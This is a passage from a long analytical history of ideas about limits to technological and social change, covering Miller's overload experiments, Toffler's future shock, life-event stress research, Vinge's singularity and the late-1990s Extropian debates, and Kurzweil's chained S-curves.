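Miller gave two reasons for the decline. A message loses information each time one component passes it to the next. A chain of components is also no faster than its slowest one, and a longer chain is more likely to include a slow component.

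The numbers aren't directly comparable, though. Miller calculated the first two from models that assume the nerve encodes information in the exact timing of its pulses. The figure of six bits depends heavily on the apparatus, since Henry Quastler had recorded 22 bits a second from people playing the piano and 24 from people reading aloud. In the group version of the task, one member called out the arrow's column, another called out its direction, a third pressed the buttons with his back to the screen, and a fourth corrected him. This is bound to be slower than one person who can see the arrows. Four people with a screen each would have handled about four times as much as one. So the experiment is better evidence about relaying messages through a hierarchy than about groups in general.

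The fall at the end of the curve matters most for human adaptation, but the human evidence was thinnest there. Miller thought that the students' output must eventually fall, but within the range he tested, it was unclear whether it fell or merely stopped rising. He also listed ways that his subjects could cope: skipping items, making errors, letting work queue, filtering out some categories, answering approximately, using several channels at once, and giving up. At high speeds, the two students mostly skipped and filtered.

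In *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*, Taylor (1971) mentions a breakdown at the American Stock Exchange in 1959, when orders suddenly quadrupled. Taylor also cites an estimate by American engineers that people in a city of five million took in roughly 300 bits a minute, against a human limit of 1,500. If the flow of information doubled every ten years, it would grow fivefold and reach that limit in about 23 years.

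But Taylor doubted that a person has one fixed capacity. In some experiments, people at first responded more slowly to one of four possible signals than to one of two, but the difference disappeared with enough practice. The psychologist George A. Miller had argued that people get around their limits by recoding what they take in into a simpler form. A child reads letter by letter, for example, while an adult takes in whole words. On this view, learning raises the limit, and adaptation depends on whether people have time to learn before the next increase.

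Bits also don't measure how much a message matters. Bernard Saltzberg, in another chapter of the Fields and Abbott volume, points out that news of a baby's being a boy carries one bit whether or not the listener is the father. A letter of dismissal may carry very little information in this sense and still severely disrupt someone's life. A limit on bits per second therefore can't be converted directly into a limit on social change.

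### Toffler's adaptive range

The writer Alvin Toffler proposed a limit to how much social change people can adapt to. He introduced the term "future shock" in "The Future as a Way of Life", a 1965 article in the magazine *Horizon*. He based the term on culture shock, the disorientation of a traveller in an unfamiliar country. Unlike the traveller, a person whose own society has changed has no familiar place to return to.

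In *Future Shock* (1970), Toffler defined future shock as the distress people suffer from "too much change in too short a time". He acknowledged Ogburn, who had compared how fast different parts of society change, but Toffler compared how fast people's surroundings change with how fast people can respond. He supposed that everyone has an adaptive range, a band of stimulation within which they can cope. Thinking deteriorates from monotony below this range, as in sensory deprivation experiments, and from overload above it. He thought rapid change could do harm whatever its direction, so a technological plateau would bring relief only once people had reached it.

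Toffler attributed the overload to transience, novelty and diversity. Transience means that people's ties to things, places, other people, organisations and ideas become shorter, as when people buy disposable goods, move house often or work in temporary teams. Novelty means situations for which past experience is no guide. Diversity is the growing number of products and ways of life to choose from, up to the point he called "overchoice", where the effort of choosing outweighs the benefit. These pressures add to one another. For example, someone who has just moved has to make many decisions at once, with few habits to fall back on.

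Toffler argued that constant change would keep setting off two reactions in the body. One was the orientation response, which the Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov had studied. When something fails to match what the brain expects, the pupils widen, the heart rate changes and attention sharpens. The other was the slower hormonal reaction to stress that Hans Selye had described, in which the adrenal glands help the body through a crisis but the body suffers some wear. Both reactions are real, but the orientation response fades when a stimulus is repeated, so a person may stop reacting to a stream of products that are new in much the same way.

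He proposed that the mind could be overloaded in its senses, its thinking and its decision-making, and he relied on Miller's work for the overload of thinking. He expected overloaded people to deny that anything had changed, retreat into a narrow speciality, cling to old routines or embrace a single explanation for everything. These responses resemble Miller's filtering and approximation, but over the course of a person's life.

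Toffler thought the effects were already visible. In a passage Taylor quotes, he took drug use, mysticism, vandalism and apathy as signs of "confusional breakdown" from too much stimulation. A year earlier, Gunther Stent had explained the hippies as a product of growing up in security and comfort. Much the same behaviour fitted both theories, so it was weak evidence for either.

### Life events and sickness at sea

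Toffler found firmer evidence in medical research. In 1967 Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published a scale of 43 life events, each with a weight for the readjustment it demands. Rahe (1978), in *Demographic and Psychosocial Characteristics of Men in the United States Navy*, describes how they obtained the weights. They gave marriage an arbitrary value of 500 and asked nearly 400 people to rate the other events in proportion. Dividing the average ratings by ten gave weights such as these:

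| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| Death of spouse | 100 |
| Divorce | 73 |
| Marriage | 50 |
| Being fired | 47 |
| Pregnancy | 40 |
| Change in financial state | 38 |
| Changing to a different line of work | 36 |
| Moving house | 20 |
| Minor violation of the law | 11 |

A person's score is the total for all events in a recent period, often six months or a year. Johnson and Sarason (1978), in *Recent Developments in Research on Life Stress*, report an early test on 88 physicians. Over the next nine months, about half of the high scorers had some change in health, compared with a quarter of the middle group and 9% of the low scorers. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because the low group contained only eleven people and the 9% was one person.

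Rahe and his colleagues ran a much larger test on the crews of US Navy ships. They asked more than 2,500 men about recent life changes before a voyage and collected the ships' medical records afterwards. Because the men answered first, a later illness could not affect what they remembered. The correlation between their life-change scores and illness was about 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

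In a sample of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.04, so the relationship was almost certainly real, but it was too weak for a ship's doctor to use the scores to pick out the men who would fall sick. A correlation of 0.12 means that life-change scores accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in illness. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 54% of the men with above-average scores would have above-average illness, compared with 46% of the others.

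Toffler wrote instead that the tenth of the Navy men with the most life change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the tenth with the least. Both descriptions can be accurate. If the men averaged 1.5 illnesses each, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a correlation of 0.12 would predict about 1.8 illnesses in the top tenth and 1.2 in the bottom tenth, a ratio of one and a half. Comparing the extremes makes a weak relationship look strong because it leaves out the 80% of men in between.

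The correlation also doesn't establish a cause, even though the scores came before the illnesses. Heavy drinking, for example, may lead a man to quarrel with his wife, lose his rank and fall ill. Johnson and Sarason cite Richard Hudgens's argument that as many as 29 of the 42 items on the questionnaire, including changes in sleeping and eating habits, could be signs or results of illness. They also cite a study in which a relationship remained after the researchers removed every event that people might have brought on themselves, so those events don't explain the whole correlation.

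The correlation of 0.12 may be too low, because the men were young and fit and both the questionnaire and the medical records were imprecise. If 40% of the variation in each measure was error, the true correlation would be 0.20. According to Johnson and Sarason, most other studies have found correlations between 0.20 and 0.30, though many of them asked people about past events after they had fallen ill. Even a correlation of 0.30 would account for only 9% of the variation in illness.

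In *Life Change and Illness Studies*, Rahe and Arthur (1976) defended the research but accepted that score and illness were only loosely connected. In early studies, about 30% of people with very high scores stayed well over the following year. Rahe and Arthur suggested that friends, past experience and psychological defences reduce the effect of events, and that people also differ in how readily they take their symptoms to a doctor. Their explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the adaptive range varies too much between people for a single limit to apply to a whole society.

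### Objections to future shock

Toffler said that people's capacity for change had discoverable limits, but he never gave a number for one. Researchers couldn't get a number from the Navy correlation, which showed only that illness tended to rise with scores. To find a threshold, they would have needed to see illness stay roughly level as scores rose and then jump at some point. A limit may exist before anyone has measured it, just as people knew that lack of sleep was harmful long before they could say how many hours were too few. But Toffler warned that society was close to the limit, and to support this he needed at least a rough idea of where it was.

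A more serious problem is that the life-events scale measures personal upheaval, not technical change. Its highest-scoring items are bereavement, divorce and prison. Better medicine and sanitation have made early bereavement much rarer, so technical progress has reduced the upheaval that this part of the scale measures. Toffler's defenders can answer that technology also affects people through their jobs. Someone who is fired, has less money, learns a new trade and moves house scores 141, which is more than the score for the death of a spouse.

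Those are mostly losses, however, and Toffler's theory requires change itself to be harmful. Holmes and Rahe had made the same assumption by counting marriage alongside divorce. In 1975 Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer separated desirable changes from undesirable ones and found that only the undesirable ones were related to depression, tension and other problems. Sarason and colleagues later found the same pattern for illness among students at a Navy submarine school, and the effect of bad events was stronger in students with little social support. If this holds generally, a slow change that ruins a town may do much more damage than a rapid one that leaves most people better off.

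Earlier generations also felt overwhelmed. In 1881 the neurologist George Beard blamed American nervousness partly on steam power, the telegraph and the newspapers, and in 1904 Henry Adams thought that the mind "would need to jump". They may have been right about their own time, since people can suffer from a change and still get through it, as the workers in Ogburn's example did. But people have made such complaints at very different speeds of change, so feeling overwhelmed is a poor guide to how near people are to a limit.

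Toffler's forecasts have a mixed record. He expected ties to places and people to keep loosening. In the 1960s about a fifth of Americans moved house every year, but by about 2020 fewer than a tenth did. The American divorce rate peaked around 1980 and has since fallen by about half. His forecast of greater diversity was more accurate, and people now have many more films and telephone contracts to choose from.

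Later readers have disagreed about the book's main argument. The futurist Richard Slaughter objected in 2002 that Toffler treated technological change as an outside force and left individuals to cope with it, even though companies and governments decide which technologies to develop. Toffler had, however, wanted public bodies to examine new technologies before they spread. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, two years after the book appeared, and closed it in 1995. Farhad Manjoo of the *New York Times* wrote in 2016 that Toffler's diagnosis was largely right and that society had stopped preparing for the future.

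## The idea of a plateau beyond understanding, 1983 to 1998

Toffler asked how much change people can bear, while Vernor Vinge asked whether they could still understand the world once something more intelligent than a human was driving the change. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, raised the question in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He compared the arrival of greater intelligence to the centre of a black hole, where physicists' usual description of space and time breaks down.

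Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium. He listed four possible sources of superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected it to speed up progress. Natural selection tests solutions on living bodies, while people test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines would be faster still and could design their own successors. Without superhuman minds, he thought, progress would only bring a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

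Vinge believed that science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future" within decades. He attributed the wall to minds that would differ from ours in kind, not just in speed. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. "Strongly" superhuman minds might exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and copy, merge or divide parts of themselves.

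Vinge liked to explain the difference with Mark Twain and a goldfish. In the version More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, someone with a time machine brings Twain to 1997 and needs only a day or two to explain how the world works. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge expected superhuman progress to leave people in the goldfish's position. According to Elon University, he told the journalist Kevin Kelly that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point".

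The opaque wall is about predicting the future, while the goldfish is about understanding it once it is explained. The novelists had trouble with prediction, and Twain could not have predicted 1997 either, but he could have followed an explanation of it. A goldfish could do neither. Vinge's evidence was mostly about prediction. His only support for the stronger claim, that no explanation would help, was the comparison with animals, which assumes that people would be more like the goldfish than like Twain.

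### An argument on a mailing list, 1997

The Extropians were a movement of people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. In September 1997 members of their mailing list argued over whether technology must level off, after a question about how the public would react to a singularity. In *Singularity: Generation gap*, Yudkowsky (1997), then aged 18, wrote that he belonged to the first generation to grow up with computers. The law he trusted most was Moore's law, the trend by which computing power doubles about every 18 months. He had also calculated that machines would reach infinite speed three years after they equalled people. If machines do the research and each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next, the doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4½ months and so on, which add up to three years.

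Damien Sullivan, a 22-year-old who posted as "The Low Golden Willow", asked whether Yudkowsky really did not believe in sigmoid curves. Yudkowsky answered that Moore's law had held for about 30 doublings. Sullivan replied that 30 doublings amount to only a factor of a billion, hardly enough to show that progress has no limits, and that the cost of chip factories seemed to be doubling too.

Another member, Keith Elis, suggested that each S-curve is just one step, since an enhanced intelligence could always invent something new and start another. Sandberg answered that technological development as a whole probably forms a sigmoid too, because the laws of physics put "a very high ceiling" on what anyone can do. He added that in the long run a civilisation's information can grow only with the cube of time, like the volume of space it can reach, because each region can hold only a limited amount.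 Such growth has no upper limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. After expanding for 1,000 years, a civilisation would need another 260 years to double its information, and after a million years it would need another 260,000.

Sandberg's ceiling is high in physical terms, but he didn't say that it lies beyond human understanding. That conclusion depends on Vinge's separate claim about minds. For example, a planet-sized computer with a familiar design would be quite easy to explain, even though it would be far beyond anyone's ability to build.

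Wei Dai, a computer engineer, agreed that technology would level off but doubted that this mattered to anyone who lived forever. A machine that never gets faster can still do any amount of computing if it runs for long enough. He asked whether physics also limits the total amount of computation before the universe ends. If it doesn't, nobody needs to build a better "galaxy brain", because a lesser machine could simulate one. Dai sensed that a limit exists, though he suspected that a lifetime of scarcity had narrowed his imagination.

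Unlimited time would not be enough, though, because a machine with a fixed memory has a finite number of possible states and must eventually repeat itself. Vinge had made a similar point in 1993, when he wrote that a mind that stayed at the same capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

Sandberg had exempted culture and information from his ceiling. Felix Ungman objected that these need technology, so he didn't see how they could develop after technology had stopped. Sandberg replied that written culture had developed nicely for centuries while pen and paper barely improved. Writing does leave room for new work, since a page of 2,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 30, can hold about 10²⁹⁵⁴ different texts. But nearly all of them are gibberish, so that total is a poor guide to how many are worth reading. Stent had argued that an art can run out of novelty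 that an audience can tell from noise.

The disagreement is partly about what "technology" means. Bostrom's definition is broad enough to include double-entry bookkeeping and much of what Sandberg called culture. Ungman's objection succeeds on that definition. On Sandberg's narrower definition, the technology at a plateau could be well within human understanding even if the things people went on to make with it were not. Similarly, most adults know how paper works, but nobody can read everything in a large library.

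### A sigmoid or a corner

Yudkowsky rejected Sandberg's curve altogether. He wrote that sigmoids apply to specific technologies, not to whole fields, and still less to enhanced intelligence. He very much doubted that there was an unbreakable limit. If there was one, he thought growth would hit it and flatten at once, producing "a hyperbolic and a constant function spliced together".

The difference lies in how the limit acts. Verhulst's brake works a little from the beginning, whereas Yudkowsky's limit has no effect until growth reaches it. In between is hyperbolic growth with a gradual brake:

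dN/dt = kN²(1 − N/K)

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point a year later, remarking that a simple "resistive term" turns any singularity into something non-singular. The next table compares three curves that start at 1, initially grow at a rate of one doubling a year, and have a ceiling of 1,000,000.

| | Logistic curve | Hyperbola with a gradual brake | Hyperbola cut off flat |
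|---|---|---|---|
| From the start to half the ceiling | 19.9 years | 1.44 years | 1.44 years |
| From a tenth of the ceiling to half | 3.2 years | 7.7 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| From half the ceiling to 99% | 6.6 years | 4.2 minutes | 45 seconds |

No factory or laboratory could work at these speeds, so the minutes are useful only for comparing the equations. On a graph of the whole climb, the hyperbola with a gradual brake would look just like Yudkowsky's corner, but the hyperbola is S-shaped, with an inflection point at two-thirds of the ceiling. Sandberg allowed for this when he told another member that the sigmoid model's slope at the inflection point could be gentle or nearly vertical. Apart from whether a limit exists, he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether the proportional growth rate rises on the way up.

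That matters a good deal to anyone who has to prepare, because growth on a logistic curve slows over years, while growth on Yudkowsky's curve is fastest at the moment it stops, so nobody would see it slow down beforehand. Stent's idea that science may progress fastest just before its end is exactly right for Yudkowsky's curve, though only partly right for a logistic one.

### Generations and the speed of change

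Yudkowsky hoped that people would adapt to such a future by growing up with it. Dan Clemmensen, a 47-year-old member, pointed out that he had first encountered a computer at 20 and was still optimistic about the singularity. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can get used to an idea, but that this one might be less shocking to his generation or the next. He admitted he was frightened that his successors' idea of the future might be as strange to him as his own was to earlier generations.

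Sandberg recalled that Robert Söderberg, in a lecture the two gave together, had asked who could adapt to nearly infinite change. The suggested answer was the computer generation, or perhaps its children, "who will scare their parents". In *Computer Generation*, Sandberg and Söderberg described this group as young people who had grown up with personal computers, mobile phones and networks. They also warned that dividing people into generations is futile, because individuals vary so much.

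Nobody in the thread had survey data. Sullivan conceded that more young people than old ones in the West were at ease with computers, though this is weak evidence that they could cope with superhuman minds. Judging from attitudes at the California Institute of Technology, where hostility to machines was uncommon, he thought only a tiny share of people would welcome Vinge's singularity.

Yudkowsky's suggested threshold was learning to use a computer before puberty, so a new generation needs ten years or more to form. But he calculated that machines would go from human level to infinite speed in three years. A society can adapt through new generations replacing old ones only if the change takes decades, so under his curve the people alive at the start would have to do nearly all the adapting.

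### Three meanings of singularity

The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who wrote *The Spike* (1997) about the singularity, reported that Sandberg had separated three meanings of "singularity" that people confused. The first was the transcension, in which people change themselves into something completely different and unknowable, for instance by uploading (copying a mind into a computer). The second was the inflection point of a huge S-shaped curve of progress. The third was the prediction horizon, the date beyond which people cannot foresee or understand much of what happens.

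A plateau is part of the definition only if the singularity is an inflection point. Broderick wrote that progress there slows and "starts to ebb". The rate of progress does start to fall at that point, but its level still has the upper half of the curve to rise. Even under this definition, the date depends on which quantity is plotted. The researcher Alexander Chislenko remarked in 1998 that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. They had watched population and then energy use until each slowed down. They then watched expansion into space, but turned to computer memory and speed before that expansion slowed. Vinge accepted this but thought computing deserved more attention than the other trends, since it could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence.

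A prediction horizon is the limit of what forecasters can foresee, so it is compatible with a plateau, endless growth or a collapse. Because the horizon moves over time, a plateau that people could not foresee in 1998 might be obvious to their grandchildren. Being unforeseeable now therefore does not make a plateau permanently beyond understanding.

Whether a transcension is beyond understanding depends on who is trying to understand it. People who had enlarged their own minds might find the plateau ordinary, though it would be incomprehensible to everyone else. Michael Lorrey argued on the list that the singularity would always stay in the future, because the ability to see ahead grows with intelligence. Vinge agreed that a person who became more than human might see only a horizon. But he compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, which is so large a change that it seems odd to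 call the child an improved embryo.

Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous of the three ideas, because people used it to end discussion by declaring that nobody could predict anything. Vinge said that the prediction horizon was part of what he had meant by "singularity". He had borrowed the word from physics to describe a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He did not mean that anything became infinite.

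### Whether smarter minds could explain themselves

Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, wanted a more focused debate. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did, not including Gunther Stent. Vinge replied to each of the 13, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join in on the Extropians list. Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, which is a much weaker claim than "completely unknowable".

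Hanson's own comment rejected the comparison of humans to goldfish. He denied that minds at each level are a mystery to those at lower levels. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people mainly because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and their language lets them describe almost any idea, including ideas about minds unlike their own. New minds might require concepts that nobody has yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think those concepts would be impossible to explain to humans. He pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in just a few years.

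Two months earlier, Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, had argued that the sciences of mind can already describe a "zoo of possible minds" and the advantages of each. Vinge would be right only if these sciences could not describe the minds that mattered most. Hanson admitted that he had been "seduced" by the apparent generality of human language and computation.

Sullivan supported him with a result from computer science. Any general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can run any other's programs, and a person with pencil and paper can carry out the same steps. He concluded that the difference between a superhuman mind and a human one is like that between a large computer and a small one, rather than that between a computer and a wristwatch.

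The argument is sound about what people can follow in principle, but following it in practice could take an enormous amount of time. A home computer in 1998 carried out roughly 300 million steps a second. A person working through one step a second, without sleep, would need nearly ten years to follow one second of its work. Even after carrying out every step, they might not see why the whole procedure works. Hanson and Sullivan therefore had a good case that people, unlike goldfish, could follow a superhuman explanation in principle, but not that they could do so within a lifetime.

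Hanson had an answer to limits of this kind, which was that individuals have them and humanity does not. Groups already understand things that no single member does, and they manage systems too complex for any one person. This is true of an airliner, whose engine, wing and software specialists each know only their own part. It changes the meaning of the claim, however. A plateau that humanity understood collectively could still leave every individual dependent on explanations they could not check. The sharing of knowledge also takes time, and Miller's experiments had shown how much a chain of people loses when they relay messages. (Later philosophers and experimenters took up the question of what people can follow.)

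Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view of superhumans increasingly plausible. In this view, the self-aware part of such a mind, which made the decisions, might be no greater than a human intellect. It would have extraordinarily good intuition because a vast society of unconscious helpers sorted the evidence for it.

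People could presumably talk to such a being. But humans often can't say where their own hunches come from, and a superhuman might be no better at explaining its own. Even a very clever listener couldn't get an explanation that the superhuman didn't have. Vinge's concession makes the superhuman more familiar without making its discoveries easier to follow. He also kept at least part of his earlier view. In a 2008 interview, which Orban republished in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people, and brought up the goldfish again.

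### Prediction without full understanding

In his comment, Bostrom separated three claims in Vinge's idea of the singularity: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the result would be unpredictable. He thought the third claim was far too strong, since it means nobody can know anything about the world afterwards. If that were so, trying to bring about a good singularity would be pointless, because no one could tell what present actions would lead to.

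He predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in a growing sphere, at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. If several competed, economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour. Because people would build the first one, it might share their goals. Each goal its makers were likely to choose would lead towards its own end state, in which the universe contained as much as possible of whatever they valued. Forecasters could then list the likely goals and work out a "track" for each.

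The argument about goals is the most ambitious and the least secure. Bostrom acknowledged that the makers might accidentally give their creation the wrong values, though he regarded this as a serious mistake and not the normal case. A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously must also list the likely mistakes, which may far outnumber the likely intentions. Bostrom also noted that even with the right goal, it could be hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would best achieve it.

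He also conceded that people might be unable to understand posthumans intuitively. They might correctly predict a universe full of pleasure without knowing what the pleasure felt like. In this respect, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, yet people could still predict much of what posthumans did.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, used Vinge's comparison with animals to argue the other side. A butterfly knows nothing about collecting, but it avoids large creatures, including people, and so sometimes escapes the net. Its crude model of humans works for the few things it needs to predict. Finney inferred that people might foresee some simple features of superhuman behaviour without coming close to understanding the thoughts behind it. His example offers limited comfort, because collectors often catch butterflies anyway.

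The physicist Michael Nielsen objected that an event need not be certain to be predictable. Forecasters could not be sure who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but they could reasonably give Bill Clinton a much better chance than Bob Dole. Nielsen thought the most promising way to predict the distant future was to rule things out. Relativity makes faster-than-light signals very unlikely. In 1982, physicists used principles of quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. No ordinary computer can quickly solve every case of some computing problems, such as finding the output of certain enormous circuits from a compact description.

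These results restrict a superhuman engineer as much as a human one. People can therefore learn from them what the plateau cannot contain, even though they may never see it. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about its politics or economics. Vinge had once suggested that a superhuman civilisation could achieve any goal that humans could state and objectively measure, but he now agreed that Nielsen had found clear counterexamples.

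Failing to predict an outcome is also different from failing to imagine it. In a July 1998 post, Sullivan observed that people in 1798 could not have predicted 1898, yet Benjamin Franklin had already imagined preserving the dead for later revival. Sullivan thought Vinge was really worried about a future whose possibilities nobody could imagine. Bostrom and Nielsen did not remove that worry, because forecasters can assign odds only to outcomes that someone has described, and a physical limit rules out some possibilities without showing what the others are.

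### How fast the change would come

Hanson was mostly satisfied with Vinge's weaker wording. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote that few thoughtful people would deny that the world might become very hard to imagine after another billion years of technical progress. The radical part of Vinge's view was that this might happen within a few years. Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that economic growth had accelerated greatly over 100,000 years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on growth.

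Hanson also questioned the idea of a mind that keeps improving itself. If such a mind makes itself 1% smarter in a month, and each gain lets it work 1% faster, its later progress still depends on how hard the next improvement is.

| Difficulty of each further 1% | Time per improvement | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Shrinks by about 1% each time | Infinite after 101 months |
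| Rises by 1% each time | Always one month | Exponential |
| Rises by 2% each time | Grows by about 1% each time | Roughly a straight line |

Hanson suspected that improvements get harder over time because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades, but Moore's law had not accelerated, because chips were also becoming harder to design. These examples make explosive growth doubtful, though they involve humans using tools, not minds that can redesign themselves.

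Finney replied that computers might matter little until they reached some threshold. After that, laboratories could produce ideas faster than society could absorb them, and he foresaw a "social shear" between people who pushed ahead and people who held back. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long been one of the limits on growth.

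The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, based his forecast on that source of delay. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would still need money, experiments, factories and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before reorganising their work enough to show clear gains in productivity.

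More gave no figures, but suppose thinking takes up 30% of the time a project needs. Making the thinking instant would then make the project only 1.4 times as fast. If thinking takes up 90% of the time, the project would become ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. The time taken by the other steps therefore limits the pace of change, wherever technology levels off. Those steps would also give people more time to adapt, because people take part in some of the slowest ones.

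Vinge doubted that dependence on people and existing technology would slow superhumans for long. He told Benford that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on the people left behind. He told Sandberg that new technologies would be so much better, and so easy to install, that even owners with huge investments in the old ones would have to switch. More had acknowledged that fully developed robots and nanotechnology, which builds machines atom by atom, could weaken his argument if they came first. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

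### A plateau caused by complexity

Vinge also took seriously the possibility that progress would level off early. At a workshop in 1992 on building a thinking machine, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another minority thought the gap might be as large as ten billion. At one doubling every 18 months, computers would need about 15 years to close the smaller gap and 50 to close the larger one. Vinge supposed that if the gap was very large, hardware might level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the work of designing anything better. The result would be a golden age and an end of progress, much as Stent had predicted. (Stent had accepted that superhuman intelligence would upset his forecast.)

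By 1998, Vinge thought software was the more likely obstacle. He proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" as an explanation that analysts in 2050 might give for why no singularity had occurred. Under this law, the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of that power adds the same fixed amount to what software can do. Making a computer a million times as powerful would add only about 20 of these increments. Vinge stressed that he was not claiming the principle was true, and that he had not said how to measure effectiveness.

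If something like it were true, a very high physical ceiling would not imply a very high plateau. Raising the limit on hardware a millionfold would raise the limit on software by only those 20 steps. Designers would fail whenever they tried to build a system too complex for them to manage, so technology would level off near the limit of what people can understand. Vinge used a similar future in his novels, where civilisations in a region called the Slow Zone stop advancing after a few hundred years and humans remember the late twentieth century as the "era of failed dreams".

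He considered this a real possibility. In a ranking dated 15 September 1998, he put a very rapid takeoff first and a failure to manage complexity second. He also suggested how to tell which was coming. If programmers kept building large systems by strict, deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to methods more like biology, and people began to describe the most powerful systems the way they describe animals, he would expect a singularity.

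Developers have since moved a long way in the second direction. They train the most capable AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they can explain only parts of how a trained system reaches its answers. These systems are useful, although Murphy's Counterpoint would have led Vinge's analysts to think that no one could build a useful system without fully understanding it.

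## One S-curve or a chain of them, 1999 to 2024

In 1997, Keith Elis suggested on the Extropians' list that each S-curve is just one step, since inventors can start another when it flattens. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil developed the same idea into a theory and collected data to support it. He presented the theory in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001), and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the essay, he discussed the usual comparison with rabbits that reach a new habitat and multiply until food and space run out. He agreed that any single technology flattens. But he expected technology as a whole to keep accelerating, because engineers who near the limit of one method switch to another, and each generation of tools helps them build the next.

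Kurzweil's main evidence was computing hardware, which had gone through five generations. The first was the electromechanical machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. Then came relay machines for wartime codebreaking, vacuum-tube computers such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, computers built from separate transistors, and finally integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth generation. Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 well-known machines. That amount doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000.

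He explained the acceleration with a simple model. Let W be people's knowledge of how to build computers and N the money they spend on computing. More knowledge means more powerful machines, and more computing means faster learning, so

dW/dt = cNW

where c is a constant. If spending stays level, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. The acceleration in his model therefore comes from rising spending, which can't outgrow the economy for ever.

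Kurzweil thought growth would run into the limits of matter and energy within a couple of centuries, so he accepted that it must flatten and disputed only the date. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow as the sixth generation of computing. He calculated that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain.

This forecast was too high by a factor of 30 to 60, or five to six doublings. A leading graphics card in 2023 cost about $1,600, a little under $1,000 in 2001 dollars, and did roughly 3 to 7 × 10¹⁴ of the low-precision calculations that neural networks use per second. The chain did continue, as graphics chips that do many calculations at once replaced ordinary processors for this work, but it did not accelerate. Kurzweil's formula had the doubling time shrinking to 11 months by 2023, and for graphics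 chips it was two years or more.

Kurzweil also claimed, more broadly, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He inferred that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He seems to have calculated this by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade, whereas a smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. He thought that people with unaided brains could not keep up with this and would have to merge with their machines. By his count, the first 25 years of the century should have contained a hundred years of progress, but this can't be checked because nobody has a unit for measuring progress.

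### What a chain of S-curves adds up to

A chain of S-curves can have almost any overall shape. Suppose that each technology levels off and the next one starts from there.

| Gain from each technology | How long each one lasts | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10 years | Exponential growth of 26% a year |
| Tenfold | 10 years, then 5, then 2½ and so on | Infinite after 20 years |
| Tenfold, then 3.2-fold, then 1.8-fold and so on | 10 years | A ceiling at 100 times the start |

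Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* mentions a chain model, Richard Coren's "logistic escalation", in which each S-curve is shorter than the last and the series ends in a singularity. Heylighen doubts that real innovations follow one another so neatly, because many spread at the same time and some take much longer than others. For example, mobile phones and the World Wide Web appeared at about the same time, but phones spread faster in most countries because they were cheaper and easier to use.

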